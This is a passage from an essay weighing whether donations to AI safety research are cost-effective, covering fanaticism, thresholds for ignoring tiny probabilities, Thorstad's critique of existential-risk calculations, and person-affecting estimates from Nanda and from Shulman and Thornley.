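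Even if fanaticism is true, it is a poor argument for giving to an AI charity. It implies that for any tiny chance, some reward is large enough to justify taking it, but 10^52 lives may not be enough, and are not if the chance is Matthews's lower figure of 10^-66. Beckstead and Thomas also show that reckless theories rank any chance of an infinite good above every finite good. A reckless donor who thought AI safety could save only 10^52 lives should therefore fund positronium research instead. A defender could answer that humanity must survive AI before it can create infinitely many lives. But the donor would then have to compare two minute chances of an infinite good without evidence about either, and that comparison would have little to do with the institute's research programme.

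Even a donor who only suspects that fanaticism is true may end up acting as if it were. Some philosophers recommend treating moral uncertainty like any other uncertainty, by weighting each theory by its probability. Beckstead and Thomas argue that under this approach, a person with any confidence in a reckless theory ends up acting recklessly, because the enormous values in that theory outweigh everything else.

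### Ignoring very small probabilities

The philosopher Bradley Monton argued in 2019 that people may ignore outcomes that are unlikely enough. Wilkinson calls one of Monton's arguments "YOLO" ("you only live once"). The usual defence of expected value is that a person who keeps choosing the option with the higher average will do better in the long run. Monton replies that nobody lives long enough for this to help with very long odds. Someone who took a different one-in-a-million chance every day would need about 1,900 years to have an even chance of winning at least once.

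Wilkinson accepts that this is reasonable when people are choosing for themselves. He thinks it is less convincing in ethics, because countless people's decisions affect how well the world goes, and if they all maximise expected value, some of the long shots will succeed. He admits that this argument is not decisive. It is also weaker for AI safety than for charity in general, because many AI safety gifts depend on the same unproven research and would fail together.

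Any rule for ignoring small chances must also specify what counts as one chance. Suppose a donor ignores everything below one in 10,000, the level Buffon proposed, and a research programme has a one in 1,000 chance of preventing an AI catastrophe some time in the next century. That is above the threshold, so the donor should take it seriously. But the donor could also split it into separate chances, one for each day on which the catastrophe would otherwise have happened. A century has about 36,500 days, so each chance is about one in 36 million, and the donor would ignore every one of them under the rule.

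Grouping together equally good outcomes, whatever their date, helps only a little. No two futures would contain exactly the same number of happy lives, so even outcomes sorted by value can be divided until each is improbable enough to ignore. A better version of the rule is to rank all the outcomes from worst to best and ignore a fixed share of the total probability at each end, such as the most extreme one in 10,000. The donor then gets the same answer however finely the outcomes are divided.

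The improved rule still handles the devil's trades badly. A person who ignores the best one in 10,000 outcomes accepts 9,205 trades and refuses the next, whatever the reward. By then the chance of living through the night is already about one in 10,000. The threshold keeps that chance from falling to 2 × 10^-22, but nearly all of the loss has already happened. A threshold of 50% would stop the trades much earlier, but it would also imply that people shouldn't wear seat belts.

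Another difficulty is where to set the threshold. A threshold of one in 10,000 would rule out both of Bostrom's calculations, while one in a quadrillion would rule out only the second. Nicholas Smith, another defender of ignoring small chances, argues that real people can't calculate with perfect precision, so any sensible rule must let them treat a sufficiently small probability as zero. Wilkinson answers that the same allowance should apply to Smith's rule. If people may ignore anything below some level because they can't be perfectly precise, they may also ignore anything below twice that level, then three times, and eventually everything.

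### How long humanity would last

A donor who is willing to act on tiny probabilities can still doubt that 10^16 lives are at stake. In *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad argues that researchers have inflated the value of reducing existential risk. His first objection concerns cumulative risk, the chance that any catastrophe ends humanity over the whole period. For 10^16 people to live on Earth, humanity has to survive this century and then ten million more. Preventing an AI catastrophe this century does not by itself reduce the risk in later centuries.

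Suppose each century has a 20% risk of extinction. If humanity survives this century, it will then last five centuries on average, counting this one. At Bostrom's figure of a billion lives per century on Earth, that makes 5 billion lives. Cutting this century's risk by a millionth of a percentage point is then worth 50 lives, compared with 100 million in Bostrom's calculation. For humanity to have even a 10^-8 chance of lasting a billion years, the risk in each century would have to stay below about one in 540,000.

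Assuming that life keeps improving raises the value of reducing risk less than one might expect. The philosopher David Thorstad modelled a case in which the second century is worth twice as much as the first, the third is worth three times as much, and so on. If *v* is the value of the present century and *r* is the risk in each century, removing a fraction *f* of this century's risk is worth *fv*/*r*. At a 20% risk per century, removing all of this century's risk is therefore worth five times the value of the century itself, which is large but not astronomical.

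The formula divides by *r*, so the work becomes less valuable as the danger in every century grows. Someone who thinks the risk is 100 times higher should consider removing a given share of it 100 times less valuable. This is uncomfortable for anyone who argues both that humanity is in great danger and that its future is vast.

They can avoid the problem if the danger is temporary. On the "time of perils" hypothesis, humanity faces a high risk for a century or so and then becomes almost perfectly safe, perhaps because a well-designed AI protects it. If that is certain, Bostrom's figure of 100 million lives applies again. In *Epistemics*, on his blog Reflective Altruism, Thorstad criticises a common defence of such hypotheses, which he calls the "nontrivial probability gambit". The defender stops claiming that the hypothesis is true and says only that it has a reasonable chance of being true.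 Thorstad objects that such hypotheses are not very plausible to begin with.

The gambit is very powerful because it multiplies even a tiny probability by a huge number of lives. If the time of perils has a 1% chance of being real, Bostrom's reduction in risk is worth about a million lives. A one-in-a-million chance still adds about 100 lives, twice the 50 that the steady 20% risk gives. A donor who wants to keep to Thorstad's estimate has to put the chance well below one in two million, and it would be hard to justify so much confidence about the next billion years. The argument therefore depends on a doubtful small probability again, as in Pascal's mugging, but it is now the probability that humanity becomes safe, and evidence about AI research has little bearing on that.

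### Counting only people alive now

Many people who work on AI safety think they can leave future lives out entirely. In 2022 Neel Nanda, a safety researcher who had recently joined Anthropic, argued that introductions to effective altruism should stop discussing the far future. He was sceptical of total utilitarianism himself and gave the distant future much less weight than people alive today. He thought that either of two claims would be enough:

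1. AI has at least a 1% chance of causing human extinction within his lifetime.
2. An engineered disease, or some other biological threat, has at least a 0.1% chance.

Nanda's own estimate for AI was 10–20%, with high uncertainty. In a world of 8 billion people, the two minimum figures come to 80 million and 8 million expected deaths. He compared the precaution he wanted to the safety of bridges and aeroplanes, which people expect to fail far less often than once in 1,000.

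Nanda's approach changes what counts as a disaster. Bostrom quotes Parfit's comparison of three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because only the second war destroys the future. For someone who counts only the living, the difference between peace and the first war is greater, because the first war kills 7.92 billion people and the second kills 80 million more. Nanda's argument doesn't require literal extinction, which he noted is a very high bar because it includes people in submarines and on remote farms.

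A reader objected that a serious problem is worth working on only if somebody has a good plan for making it better, and that researchers disagreed about whether much of the existing safety work helped at all. Nanda called this a fair point. Even if his two percentages stay the same, the value of a career in the field depends heavily on how much the work reduces the risk. He had said that fewer than 500 people were working on the problem. Suppose that another 500 careers would remove a hundredth of a 1% risk. Each would save 1,600 people on average. Saving that many with malaria nets would cost $6.4 million at about $4,000 per life, the figure in Kosonen's example. If the 500 careers removed only a ten-thousandth of the risk, each would save 16 people on average, and a professional could do as much by donating $64,000.

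Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley (2023) did include an estimate of what money could achieve. Their argument was about governments, which already pay to reduce small risks of death. The US Department of Transportation was then willing to spend $11.8 million on a safety measure for each life it was expected to save. Shulman and Thornley estimated that $32 billion a year, or about $100 per American, would raise the chance of getting through the decade without a catastrophe by one in 200. The money would go towards preventing nuclear war and pandemics as well as AI disasters. Over ten years it would come to $320 billion:

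| People counted | Expected lives saved | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|
| 330 million Americans | 1.65 million | about $194,000 |
| 8 billion people worldwide | 40 million | $8,000 |

By the department's standard, this spending is an excellent bargain even if only the benefits to Americans are counted. It would break even if it reduced the risk by only about one in 12,000, a sixtieth of the estimated reduction. The calculation leaves out future generations and uses no tiny probabilities.

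The one in 200 figure is the weakest input. Toby Ord guesses that humanity has a one in six chance of an existential catastrophe this century. If the risk is the same in every decade, it is about 1.8% per decade, and the programme would have to remove more than a quarter of that. Thornley answers complaints about invented numbers by saying that doing nothing also relies on a guess, that the risk is low, so people may as well use their best guess. That is fair, but guessing the size of a danger is different from guessing how much $320 billion would reduce it, and nobody has tried such a programme.

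A reader also questioned the comparison with road safety. Congress decides most of the department's budget and spends much of it on wider highways, which tend to increase deaths, so the $11.8 million figure is a poor guide to what the government pays to save a life. The same reader cited a study of protected bicycle lanes in Bogotá and Guangzhou whose results imply a cost of roughly $15,000 to $24,000 per life saved if the lanes last for 30 years. The results of a study of bicycle lanes in New York were too uncertain to support a conclusion. If the more favourable figures are right, an American government that cared only about its own citizens should build bicycle lanes before it pays $194,000 per life to prevent catastrophes.

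The comparison is also less favourable for a donor than for a government. Even counting everyone on Earth, the programme costs $8,000 per life, about twice as much as malaria nets. Salamon's figure was 12.5 cents, which is 64,000 times lower. Part of that gap could be real, because early gifts to a neglected problem may achieve far more than the average dollar in a $320 billion programme.

A donor who cares even slightly about future people needs much smaller numbers than Bostrom's. Carey suggested supposing that each of the next dozen generations matters a tenth as much as people alive now, so that together they count for 1.2 times the present population. Adding them to the Shulman and Thornley estimate lowers the cost per life saved from $8,000 to about $3,600, slightly less than the cost with malaria nets. If the programme reduced the risk by only one in 2,000, a donor would have to count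 about 19 future generations fully to break even. Those generations would total about 150 billion people, less than a sixty-thousandth of the smallest future population in Bostrom's paper.
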